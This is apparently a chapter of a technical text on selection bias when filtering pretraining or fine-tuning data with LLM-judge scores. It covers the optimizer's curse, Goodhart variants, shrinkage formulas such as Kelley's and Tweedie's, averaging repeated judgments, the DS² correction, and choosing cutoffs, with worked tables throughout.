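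*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that does not assume a normal distribution. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's and its true value is no higher, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Which option is B depends only on the true values, not on the errors in the estimates, so B's overestimate averages zero and A's averages zero or more.

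The argument also applies to a filter that keeps a fixed number of documents. If we compare the kept documents with an equal number of the truly best ones, the same inequalities hold for the totals. The size of the overstatement depends on the shapes of the distributions, but its direction requires only that the judge's errors average zero at each level of quality. Real scores meet this condition only roughly, because their scales have a floor and a ceiling. A judge that scored all documents harshly enough could also hide the overstatement.

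The curse weakens when the options truly differ, because luck then decides fewer of the choices. Smith and Winkler spaced three options one error standard deviation apart and found that the best one won 73% of the time. The paper reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but the simulation was faulty, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the whole table, raising this figure to 0.54. The curse therefore fades more slowly than the paper first suggested. At a spacing of 2, the best option wins 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, not 0.05. Errors common to all the options also weaken the curse, since they don't affect which option wins.

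Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a perfectly good decision even though the estimate is too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post on *The optimizer's curse*. Gelman's example also shows that averaging does not remove the bias. Suppose a team uses measured accuracy to pick the better of two prompts for each of 35 languages, then reports the average accuracy of the winners. Each winner's measured accuracy is too high on average, so the overall figure is too high as well, however many languages there are.

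Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several variants. The filter in the running example is their "regressional" variant, in which the measure equals the goal plus normal noise. Keeping everything above a threshold then selects for high noise as well as a high goal value. This variant is unavoidable for any imperfect measure. In their "extremal" variant, the relationship between measure and goal is different at extreme values. For example, a judge might score ordinary web pages accurately but give uninformative scores to the machine-generated quiz pages that make up its highest-scoring documents. The shrinkage factor estimated from ordinary pages would then not apply to the kept set.

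Plant and animal breeders have used the central formula for decades under the name of the breeder's equation:

response to selection = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average in some trait, such as milk yield or height. Heritability is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on to their offspring, and the response is how far the offspring exceed the old average. If the chosen parents exceed the average by 10 units and heritability is 0.3, the offspring will exceed it by 3. In a filter, the kept documents' mean score corresponds to the selection differential, the shrinkage factor to heritability, and the documents' true quality to the response. Breeders can check the prediction by measuring the next generation, but a team that filters documents has to collect labels to check it.

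### A measured check on rewritten instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula directly on a different kind of selection in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models improve their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving math problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the system tried them on a set of test questions and considered the best performer.

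For the best of four candidates, the only change to the formula is to replace φ(z)/p with 1.03, the average of the largest of four standard normal draws. The formula then predicts the ratio of the winner's true advantage to its measured advantage, both relative to the average of its round.

To estimate the true advantage, Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 further questions. They split these questions at random 200 times, each time using between 8 and 256 of them to pick a winner and the rest to measure how good the winner was. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the predicted ratio of true to measured advantage differed from the observed ratio by an average of 0.064 when the prediction assumed normal distributions, and 0.034 when it used the actual distribution of the versions' effects. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, its true advantage was between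 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

The normal version did worse because the true effects were not normal. Most rewrites changed accuracy only a little, but a few were disastrous. Those failures increased the variance of the true effects, and therefore the shrinkage factor, but didn't help distinguish between good rewrites. A document pool could easily have the same shape, with a long tail of obvious junk below a large group of similar, decent pages. In such a pool, a slope fitted to all documents would overstate the differences in quality near a high cut.

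This was a test of the formula under favorable conditions, since its inputs came from the same data as the outcomes. Hu and Tang also made a harder comparison, in which the assumptions about true effects came from separate pilot runs. The system adopted a new instruction only if it measured better than the old one, which works much like a cut. Among 72 changes adopted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by this much:

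| Questions used for selection | Predicted overstatement (points) | Observed overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, the predictions matched the outcomes closely on average, but the errors in individual settings were larger. On one task the formula predicted 7.0 points and the outcome was 12.9, and on another it predicted 5.9 and the outcome was 1.9, with only four to six changes in each case. The formula seems reliable for the average size of the effect but much less so for any one case. The experiment also provides little evidence about stable judge bias, because its errors came from the choice of test questions and fresh questions remove them.

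### Why a stricter cut still helps in this model

In the normal model, stricter filtering keeps better documents on average, even though the overstatement also grows. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the overstatement from 1.24 to 1.88, and it raises mean true quality by the same amount. Expected quality increases with score at every level. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional variant the most benign of the four and advises choosing the option with the highest measure anyway. Doing better requires a measure that correlates more closely with the goal.

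Regression to the mean alone therefore cannot explain why stricter filtering would lower the quality of the kept documents. Nor can it explain why a stricter filter might produce a worse language model, as happened in an early experiment by Leo Gao. Such results must have another cause, such as differently distributed errors, a criterion that misses what the model needs, or a loss of variety and volume.

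The scores are less informative within the kept set. In the running example, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.71 in the whole pool, 0.38 within the top tenth and 0.30 within the top hundredth. The cut removes most of the variation in the scores, and much of what remains is error. A developer who labels only kept documents and finds a correlation of 0.38 might conclude that the judge is nearly useless, even though filtering by its scores raised mean quality by more than a standard deviation.

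El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how this correlation changes as selection becomes stricter. They proved that when quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. They call the Goodhart effect weak when further selection stops helping and strong when it does harm. Which one occurs depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

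### When errors have heavier tails than quality

Normal distributions have light tails, meaning that values quickly become rarer farther from the mean. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. If quality and error are both normal, a score of 8 in the running example is therefore far more likely to combine 4 points of quality with 4 points of error than to consist of 8 points of error alone. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) uses this reasoning to explain why strict selection on a normal measure still yields quality.

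A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. When the judge's errors have a heavy tail and document quality does not, a very high score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary document.

A small change to the running example has much the same effect over the range of cuts a filter might use. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of documents, as before, but 5 for a random 1%. These might be pages with garbled text or an unusual layout that the judge cannot handle. True quality has the same distribution in both groups.

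| Kept fraction | Mean true quality, original example | Mean true quality, 1% of documents with large errors | Share of kept documents with large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.21 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.52 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.35 | over 99% |

At a kept fraction of 10%, the difference is negligible. At 0.1%, almost all the kept pages are ones the filter cannot score reliably, and they are barely better than the pool. The usual checks would barely reveal the problem. The correlation between score and true quality in the whole pool falls only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 300 labeled documents would contain about three of these pages.

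Neyman shows the same effect in individual scores. If half of the medical trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a result of 2.5, then falls to about 0.53 at a result of 4 or 5, because a result that high probably came from one of the noisy trials. It later rises again, since even a noisy trial provides some evidence. When the amount of noise varies continuously with no upper limit (Neyman uses a log-normal distribution), expected quality peaks at 0.57, at a result of about 2.8, then keeps falling, so a better result above that point is a reason to think less of the treatment. If a team could identify the noisy cases in advance, for instance because they all belonged to one genre, it could discount their scores separately.

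*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes for selection above a threshold, assuming that errors are independent of quality. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential curve, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality of the selected items grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, mean quality eventually returns to the pool mean, the same as choosing at random, because the selected items owe their high scores to large errors.

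Stricter selection can lower mean quality even when the measure correlates very highly with quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted a case in which quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors followed a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The errors were so small overall that the correlation between measure and quality exceeded 0.9999. As selection became stricter, mean quality rose at first and then dropped sharply back to its starting level.

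They derive a rule of thumb from such cases: keep at least the top 14% of documents when the correlation is 0.99, and at least about half when it is 0.9. At the running example's correlation of 0.71, the rule would rule out any filtering. That is too pessimistic for an ordinary judge, because the rule assumes very small errors, power-law tails and a firm upper limit on quality. If document quality has a heavier tail than the judge's errors, the conclusion reverses, and the highest scores are the most trustworthy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise summarizes the earlier results as depending on which tail is heavier.

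There is little direct evidence about which case applies to document filters. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They used one called Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were approximately normal. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the models in the study are now old.

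Judges that score documents from 0 to 5 cannot be off by more than 5 points, so their errors are not heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. The practical danger is that documents with the top score are no better than those one level below, or even worse. The audit by Minder and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because Claude rated most of the documents with the top harm score as harmless or nearly so. In the normal model, most wrongly selected documents fall just short of the cutoff, but these fell far short of it. Large errors may have been unusually common, or truly harmful documents may have been so rare that even moderately common errors outnumbered them. Labels for documents at every score level would help distinguish these explanations.

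The theorems of Kwa and colleagues also assume that the errors are independent of quality. Thomas and Kwa point out that, under this assumption, the kept documents are on average no worse than a random sample. Without it, they can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the worst items have the heaviest error tails. As selection becomes stricter in this example, the mean quality of the selected items falls without limit. Web pages written to look authoritative and attract search traffic are an obvious candidate for this pattern, because their quality is low and the judge probably scores them much too high.

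## Reducing the noise and correcting the scores

Averaging several scores of the same document reduces the error, so the filter keeps better documents. Correcting the scores with a formula makes the reported quality more accurate, but the simplest formula selects the same documents. A correction changes the selection only when it adjusts equal scores by different amounts, for instance because one genre is harder to judge than another.

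### Averaging repeated scores

If the same judge scores every document k times and the team averages the results, the variance of the run-to-run noise falls to 1/k of its original size. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910 to predict how much a longer test would improve on a shorter one, gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of k averaged scores = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

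where r is the repeat reliability of a single score.

Suppose first that all the error in the running example is run-to-run noise. Then r is 0.5, and averaging four scores raises the reliability to 0.8. Without stable bias, the shrinkage factor equals the reliability, so it also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the mean true quality of the top tenth rises from 1.24 to 1.57. The gains diminish quickly. Averaging two scores gives a reliability of 0.67, but reaching 0.9 takes nine.

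Stable bias limits how much averaging repeated scores can help. If it accounts for half the error variance, averaging four scores reduces the total error variance from 1 to 0.625, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.62, and no number of repeats can raise the factor above 0.67. A team that applied the formula to its repeat reliability would miss this limit, because that reliability would rise from 0.75 to 0.92.

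Using different judges also averages out part of the stable bias. In the running example, 0.1 of the bias variance depends on the prompt's wording, 0.2 is specific to the judge and 0.2 is common to all LLM judges.

| Scores per document | Error variance | Shrinkage factor | Mean true quality of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Four from the same judge | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
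| Unlimited, from the same judge | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| One from each of two judges, with different prompts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| One from each of four judges, with different prompts | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited judges and prompts | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.60 |

One score from each of two judges works slightly better than four scores from one judge, with half as many calls. Adding more judges, however many, does not remove the bias they all share.

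The table assumes that the judges are equally accurate. In this example, adding a second judge to a simple average would make the scores less accurate if its error variance exceeded 2.6. A judge whose scores are more spread out also has more influence on the average, so the team should put the scores on a common scale first. If it has careful labels, it can fit a model that predicts them from all the judges' scores together, then use the fitted weights to combine the scores.

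Scoring the same document repeatedly with a distilled classifier does not help. Repeated calls to the LLM judge can improve the labels the classifier learns from, but training on many labels already cancels much of their random noise, so the extra calls are probably better used on new documents or a different judge.

When a judge scores the whole pool, spending the budget on new documents can also be better than rescoring the same ones. Scoring 40 million documents once costs as much as scoring 10 million four times. If all the error is run-to-run noise and the team keeps a million documents, the mean true quality is 1.65 with the larger pool and 1.57 with the smaller one. The larger pool has this advantage only if the extra documents are as good as the rest and the errors have no heavy tail. Its scores would also overstate the quality of the kept set by 1.65 points, compared with 0.39 for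 the smaller pool.

Averaging makes the scores less spread out, so the team has to reset the cut. In the all-noise example, if the team averaged four scores per document, the old cut of 1.81 would keep only 5% of the pool.

### Rescoring documents near the cut

Most documents score so far below the cut that more scoring would be very unlikely to raise them above it. A team can therefore use fewer judge calls by scoring every document once, setting a looser cut, and rescoring only the documents above it. The team then averages all the scores of each shortlisted document and applies the final cut to the averages.

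| Plan, when all the error is run-to-run noise | Scores per document in the pool | Mean true quality of the final top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Score everything once | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Score the top 20% three more times | 1.6 | 1.50 |
| Score the top 30% three more times | 1.9 | 1.54 |
| Score everything four times | 4.0 | 1.57 |

Rescoring the top 30% achieves about nine tenths of the possible gain with less than half the compute. A different or stronger judge is a good choice for this rescoring, because repeated scores from the original judge would not reduce its stable bias.

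When the filter keeps a small share of the pool, documents far above the cut are worth rescoring because there are few of them and their scores are the most inflated. In the 30% plan, a document with a first score of 3.5, almost twice the one-score cut, has about an 11% chance of missing the final selection.

For a harm filter, the same plan means rescoring the documents it would remove and those just below the cut. In the corpus of Minder and colleagues, 12.9% of documents had a harm score of 2 or more, so rescoring that group would cover every document removed at a cut of 3 and those just below it. That would still be about 65 million documents.

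The team has to rescore documents on both sides of the final cut. Rescoring only those that passed can remove bad documents but cannot recover good ones that failed. Rescoring only those that failed, and admitting any that pass the second time, amounts to judging them by the higher of two scores.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Taking the higher of two scores, as *Safety Pretraining* does for harm scores, biases the result upward because it favors the score with the more positive error. It also ranks documents less accurately than averaging does.

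Suppose a judge scores every document twice, and its errors are all run-to-run noise. If the team keeps every document whose higher score is at least 1.81, it will keep 17% of the pool, compared with 10% if each document were scored once. The mean true quality of the kept documents will be 1.14. If the team instead kept the 17% with the highest average scores, the mean would be 1.22.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, tried something similar with fine-tuning examples. They pooled about 8,000 examples that had received the top score from three judges and added 2,000 that all three had scored one level lower. A Llama model trained on this set averaged 58.2 on five benchmarks. Models trained on 10,000 examples picked by a single judge's scores averaged between 58.1 and 58.7, so combining three judges in this way had no visible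 benefit over using one.

### Shrinking scores toward the mean

Once the scoring is done, the team can still correct each score for the noise that remains. The simplest correction is Kelley's formula, named after the psychologist Truman Kelley:

estimated true quality = pool mean + shrinkage factor × (score − pool mean).

In the running example, the pool mean is 0 and the factor is 0.5, so a document that just reaches the cut of 1.81 has an estimated quality of 0.91. The estimate is rough for a single document, because the true quality of documents with that score has a standard deviation of 0.71. These errors nearly cancel when averaged over the whole kept set, and the formula reduces the reported mean from 2.48 to the correct 1.24.

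The factor has to come from careful labels, because repeat reliability would correct too little.

When every document has the same shrinkage factor and mean, the formula doesn't change the ranking. The filter keeps the same documents if the team also applies the formula to the cutoff, and only the accuracy of the reported scores improves. If the team applied the old cutoff of 1.81 to the corrected scores, a document would need a raw score of 3.62 to pass, and only 0.5% of the pool would.

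Corrected scores are also unsuitable for counting good documents, because they are less spread out than true quality. In the running example, 2.3% of documents have a true quality above 2, but 7.9% have a raw score above 2 and only 0.2% have a corrected score above 2.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on rewritten instructions rather than documents. With 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinking them by a factor estimated from the loop's own earlier results brought their mean within 0.6 points of the true mean. The factor was imprecise when estimated from a single run, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. A document filter has far more items for estimating the spread of the scores, but it needs labels to measure how much of the error is stable bias.

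### Tweedie's formula

Kelley's formula pulls every score toward the mean in the same proportion. That is correct when quality and error both follow normal curves, but a real pool may consist of a large mass of poor pages and a small group of good ones. Tweedie's formula allows for this by using the shape of the score distribution:

corrected score = S + error variance × slope of log m(S),

where m(S) is the density of scores, roughly the height of a smooth histogram at S. If the histogram is falling at S, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. The reason is that a falling histogram has more documents just below S than just above it, so a document at S is more likely to have come up from below through a positive error than down from above through a negative one. In the running example the slope is −S/2 and the error variance is 1, so the corrected score is S/2, as with Kelley's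 formula.

Suppose instead that 95% of pages have a true quality of 0, 5% have a true quality of 4, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Corrected by Kelley's formula | Corrected by Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

A page that scores 2 is almost certainly poor, and one that scores 4 is almost certainly good. Tweedie's formula accounts for this, while Kelley's gives both pages middling values that no page in the pool has.

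In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron examined the formula as a remedy for the winner's curse and credited Robbins with first publishing it in 1956. Geneticists have the same problem when they scan the genome for variants linked to a disease and report the strongest links. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* points out that the formula can be used without knowing the distribution of the true effects. An analyst needs only the distribution of the measured effects, and can estimate it by dividing their range into equal bins, counting the values in each and fitting a smooth curve to the counts.

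For a document filter, the error variance is the hard input to estimate. The formula assumes normal errors of known variance, but repeated scoring measures only the run-to-run part. In the running example, using an error variance of 0.5 instead of 1 would give 0.75 × S, which repeats the mistake of using repeat reliability as the shrinkage factor. The formula also needs a smooth range of scores, such as a classifier's continuous output or an average of many runs. A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 5 produces no slope to measure.

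*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the formula is an exact identity only if the score density could have arisen by adding normal noise to some distribution of true values. A curve fitted directly to the counts may not meet this condition, and the corrected scores are then not valid estimates under any assumption about quality. If a corrected score falls as the raw score rises, either the fitted curve has a false bump or the errors have unequal variance, because this cannot happen with normal errors of equal variance. The analyst can instead estimate the distribution of true quality first and compute the corrections from it, but the result then depends on the kind of distribution the analyst allows.

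When judge errors are normally distributed with equal variance, Tweedie's formula improves on Kelley's estimates but keeps the documents in the same order. Justifying a different order requires information beyond the score.

### When one genre has noisier scores

The most useful extra information is how noisy the score is. In the earlier example of textbooks and forum posts, the filter kept more documents from the genre with noisier scores, and those documents were worse. Suppose the two genres are equally common, true quality again has a variance of 1 in both, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.25 for textbooks and 1 for forum posts. With a cut of 2, the filter keeps 7.9% of the forum posts, with a mean true quality of 1.32, and 3.7% of the textbook pages, with a mean of 1.96.

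In a paper presented in 1982, Morris treated the general case in which each estimate has its own error variance. Each score then gets its own shrinkage factor, which is 0.8 for the textbooks and 0.5 for the forum posts. A textbook page with a raw score of 1.7 has an expected quality of 1.36, so it ranks above a forum post with a raw score of 2.5, whose expected quality is 1.25.

If the filter ranks documents by corrected score and keeps as many as before, a textbook page needs a raw score of 1.58 and a forum post needs 2.53. These cutoffs exactly swap the two genres' rates.

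| Rule | Textbook pages kept | Forum posts kept | Mean true quality of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut on raw scores | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.52 |
| The same share of each genre | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.60 |
| One cut on corrected scores | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.63 |

Keeping the same share of each genre gives about three quarters of the improvement, and it does not require the team to know the error variances. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied hiring and college admissions, where an assessor may judge candidates from one group less precisely than those from another. They proved that if true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and the estimates are right on average, equal selection rates always yield better selections than a single cut, except when exactly half the candidates pass, where the two rules coincide.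 A single cut favors the noisier group when it selects fewer than half of the candidates and the other group when it selects more. A harm filter that removes the highest-scoring few percent of documents will therefore remove too many from the genres it judges least reliably.

The benefit of equal rates is less certain if the selected documents then get a second, accurate reading. Emelianov and colleagues found that equal rates still help when the shortlist is either barely longer than the final selection or very long. At lengths in between, they can do some harm, though much less than the good they do at other lengths. The harm probably occurs because the noisier group's true quality is harder to predict from the first score, which leaves more good candidates in that group to be found by a second reading.

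Keeping documents at equal rates across genres is a poor rule when the genres really differ in quality. If textbooks are better on average, the filter should keep more of them, and the correction should pull each score toward the mean of its own genre. With a shrinkage factor of 0.5, a score of 2 would be corrected to 1.5 in a genre with a mean of 1, but to 1 in a genre with a mean of 0. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula in this way by replacing the slope of the overall score density with the slope among documents that share the same known features. The correction's accuracy depends on how well the analyst estimates that slope, and the slope is harder to estimate in a small group.

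Group means are risky when they come from the judge's own scores. If the judge overrates encyclopedic prose by half a point, reference pages will have a high average score, and the correction will treat that bias as a real difference in quality. It will then pull a good forum post down toward a low mean while keeping a mediocre reference page's score high. Both the means and the shrinkage factors need to come from careful labels. With 50 labels per genre, a factor of 0.8 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.5, so using the same factor for every genre is safer unless the labels show a clear difference.

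### DS²: using the scores of similar documents

Pang and colleagues developed DS², a correction that needs no labels and compares each document's score with the scores of similar documents. In 2024 they tested it on about 300,000 fine-tuning examples, each an instruction and a response, from five open collections. A judge rated every example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity, informativeness and overall quality, and the team condensed the overall ratings to a scale from 0 to 5.

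DS² describes the judge's errors with a score transition matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the judge reports score j when the true score is i. A perfect judge's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unlike a single error variance, the matrix can represent a judge that is accurate about poor examples but often confuses good ones with average ones.

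Estimating the matrix normally requires true scores. DS² instead uses an embedding model to find each example's two nearest neighbors. It assumes that all three examples have the same true score and that the judge's errors on them are independent. It can then estimate how often the judge is wrong from the disagreement among their scores.

A scale with only two scores, "poor" and "good", shows how this works. Suppose 30% of examples are truly good, and the judge calls 20% of the good ones poor and 10% of the poor ones good. The judge then scores a single example as good with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, both members of a neighboring pair with probability 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.199, and all three members of a trio with probability 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.154. These three figures would be equal if the judge were perfect, and would be 0.31, 0.096 and 0.030 if the scores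 were pure chance.

The team counts these three frequencies and solves the equations for the three unknowns: the share of good examples and the two error rates. Single scores and pairs give only two independent equations, so the method needs trios. Swapping the labels "good" and "poor" fits the counts equally well, so the team also has to assume that the judge is right more often than wrong. The principle is the same with six scores, though there are many more equations and unknowns.

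Bayes' rule then converts the matrix into the probability that a reported score is wrong:

share of score i that is wrong = 1 − (probability of reporting i when i is true × true share of i) ÷ reported share of i.

In the two-score example, the share of good scores that are wrong is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.31, or 23%, so about 7,000 of 31,000 good scores would be wrong. The matrix gives the number of wrong scores but doesn't identify them, so DS² picks the examples whose scores agree least with those of their neighbors and gives them the score that the neighbors favor. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave a 5 to the response "French" on a task that only asked for the language of a sentence, and DS² changed the score to 1.

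Rare scores are harder to correct. Most examples scored near the middle of the scale, so an example with a 5 usually had neighbors with lower scores, and the correction tended to pull it down toward 3. The researchers added a confidence setting to limit the number of changes, but the corrected data still had fewer high scores and many more 3s. Some of this shift is ordinary regression to the mean. The rest may have come from good examples losing their high scores because they had mediocre neighbors.

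To add variety, the last step of DS² gives each example a long-tail diversity score, which is higher when the example is less similar to its nearest neighbors. DS² then sorts the examples by corrected score, breaks ties by diversity score, and keeps the first 10,000, or 3.3% of the pool.

Pang and colleagues trained three small models on the selected examples and averaged their results on five benchmarks. In each of the last three columns, the first figure is for selection without score correction and the second is for the full method.

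| Model trained | Random 10,000 | All 300,000 | DS², GPT-4o-mini as judge | DS², Llama 3.1 8B as judge | DS², Mistral 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 60.2 → 61.4 | 59.2 → 60.2 | 60.7 → 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 → 52.0 | 50.0 → 51.1 | 51.4 → 51.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.8 | 38.0 | 36.1 → 36.6 | 35.5 → 37.4 | 37.7 → 38.0 |

Training on 3.3% of the data gave better results than training on all of it with Llama 3.1, but the best selection only equaled the full data with Llama 2. Score correction raised the average in eight of the nine comparisons, and the mean gain across all nine was 0.8 points. It also helped in 10 of 12 cases when the researchers applied it to two other selection methods. The consistency is encouraging, but with Llama 3.1, most of the advantage over the full data was there before any correction.

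The individual gains are also within the range of chance. The largest gain for Llama 3.1, from 60.2 to 61.4, came almost entirely from a mathematics benchmark where accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.5%. The researchers used only 200 of its questions, so the difference is 11 questions. Of the other four benchmark results, two improved and two got worse.

The weakest part of DS² is its assumption that neighboring examples deserve the same score. An embedding model places texts on the same subject close together, so a correct answer can be neighbors with a wrong one that differs by a single word. If neighbors deserve different scores, DS² mistakes their disagreement for judge error and corrects too much. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that their ratings cover more than correctness and that averaging over the whole pool dilutes the effect of a few violations. They also cite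 earlier work on images in which the approach still did well when 20% of cases broke the assumption. Finally, they show that corrected scores agree better with those of neighboring examples. For the Llama judge, the share of examples whose average gap from their neighbors' scores was at most one point rose from 58% to 79%. But the correction works by moving scores toward those of the neighbors, so agreement would rise even if the assumption were false.

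Stable judge bias has the opposite effect, making DS² correct too little. If a judge overrates encyclopedic prose, it will overrate both an encyclopedic page and its similar neighbors. Their scores will agree, and DS² treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. The method can therefore remove errors peculiar to one document, including run-to-run noise, but not a preference for a whole style or genre. It also uses one matrix for the entire pool, although judges are less accurate in some genres than in others. The researchers suggest separate matrices for different groups as future work. The diversity step favors examples with distant neighbors, for which the neighbors' scores are the least reliable guide.

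The correction took 25 minutes on CPUs, compared with six hours of GPU time for the ratings. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues, including two of the developers of DS², used the correction to divide the same five collections into high and low scorers. They then had a language model combine and rewrite low-scoring examples. Three small models trained on the 54,888 resulting examples did better on average than the same models trained on the full data, so examples with low corrected scores could still contain useful material.

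That experiment doesn't test the correction. Yang and colleagues describe the corrected scores as estimates rather than verified measures of quality, and they ran DS² as a competing method only on the low-scoring examples. Neither team compared corrected scores with human labels on a random sample. A developer who wants to use DS² can check whether the corrected scores predict human labels better than the raw scores do, using the few hundred labels already collected to measure the judge.

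## Choosing where to cut

The cut determines which documents the filter keeps, how many it keeps and how good they are on average. The table shows the effect of moving the cut by 0.3 points in either direction in the running example. The last column compares the kept set with a set of the same size selected using the scores of a second judge, which is equally accurate but makes independent errors.

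| Cut | Kept fraction | Mean true quality | Documents that the second judge would also keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 14.3% | 1.12 | 38% |
| 1.81 | 10.0% | 1.24 | 32% |
| 2.11 | 6.8% | 1.37 | 28% |

Raising the cutoff from 1.51 to 2.11 discards more than half of the documents kept at the lower cutoff but improves the mean true quality of those that remain by only 0.25 points.

### Small shifts and large jumps in size

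For a small shift in the cut,

change in kept fraction ≈ density of scores at the cut × shift.

The density is the height of the score histogram at the cut, with the histogram scaled to a total area of 1. It is 0.124 at a cut of 1.81, so lowering the cut by 0.1 points adds about 1.2% of the pool. Because the filter keeps 10% of the pool, the kept set grows by about an eighth. If the filter kept the top 1%, lowering its cut by the same amount would enlarge the kept set by about a fifth.

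Making the judge 0.1 points more lenient has the same effect as lowering the cut by 0.1 points, and changing the rubric can shift scores much further. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a corpus of text from PDF files, includes an extreme case. The company had one judge score documents under several rubrics and trained a classifier on each set of scores. Two of the rubrics rated educational value from 0 to 5. A cut of 1.5 on one removed 93.5% of the documents, while a cut of 3.5 on the other removed 80.3%. Under the first rubric, high scores are only for material that suits schoolchildren, whereas advanced research can also score high under the second.

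When scores are whole numbers, the kept fraction changes in jumps. Minder and colleagues found this distribution of harm scores in their pretraining data, counting each document once:

| Harm score | Share of documents | Share flagged with the cut at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

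Lowering the cut from 3 to 2 would flag roughly 40 million more documents in a corpus of 500 million. The share of tokens flagged can differ from the share of documents. Documents that scored 3 or more made up 5.5% of the tokens in the training corpus.

### Ties at the cut

No cutoff on this scale flags exactly 8% of documents. To reach 8%, the team would have to flag everything that scored 3 or more and about 40% of the documents that scored 2. Choosing those at random is fair, but two random draws would share only 40% of the documents they picked. Choosing by file order would be worse, because in a corpus stored source by source, the first source would supply most of the flagged documents.

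Ties probably decided most of the removals in one experiment by Reddy and colleagues. As a comparison for their own method, they had an LLM judge score the Tulu 3 fine-tuning examples from 0 to 5 for harm, then removed the 20% with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different subsets, including math problems, code and tables. Almost everything in these subsets probably scored 0, and after removing all the examples with higher scores, the filter filled the rest of its quota with a random 15.4% or so of the zeros. This is more likely than Reddy and colleagues' explanation for the nearly equal rates for math, which is that the judge relies on surface content.

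If so, only about 5.4% of the collection scored above 0, since 5.4% plus 15.4% of the remaining 94.6% comes to 20%. Nearly three quarters of the removed examples would then have been chosen at random. With the same scores but a different random seed, only about 38% of the removed examples would have been the same.

A team can avoid this by using a finer score, such as a classifier's unrounded output or the average of several runs. It can also have a second judge score only the tied documents, or accept one of the fractions the scale allows.

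### How much the membership changes

Two filters can keep mostly different documents even when they keep the same number and the average quality is the same. When each filter keeps the top tenth in the running example, the overlap depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Second scoring | Correlation with the first | Shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same prompt | 0.75 | 51% |
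| Same judge, reworded prompt | 0.70 | 47% |
| Different judge, reworded prompt | 0.60 | 39% |
| Judge with fully independent errors | 0.50 | 32% |

Stricter cuts reduce the overlap. Two judges with independent errors would share 67% of their top halves but only 13% of their top hundredths.

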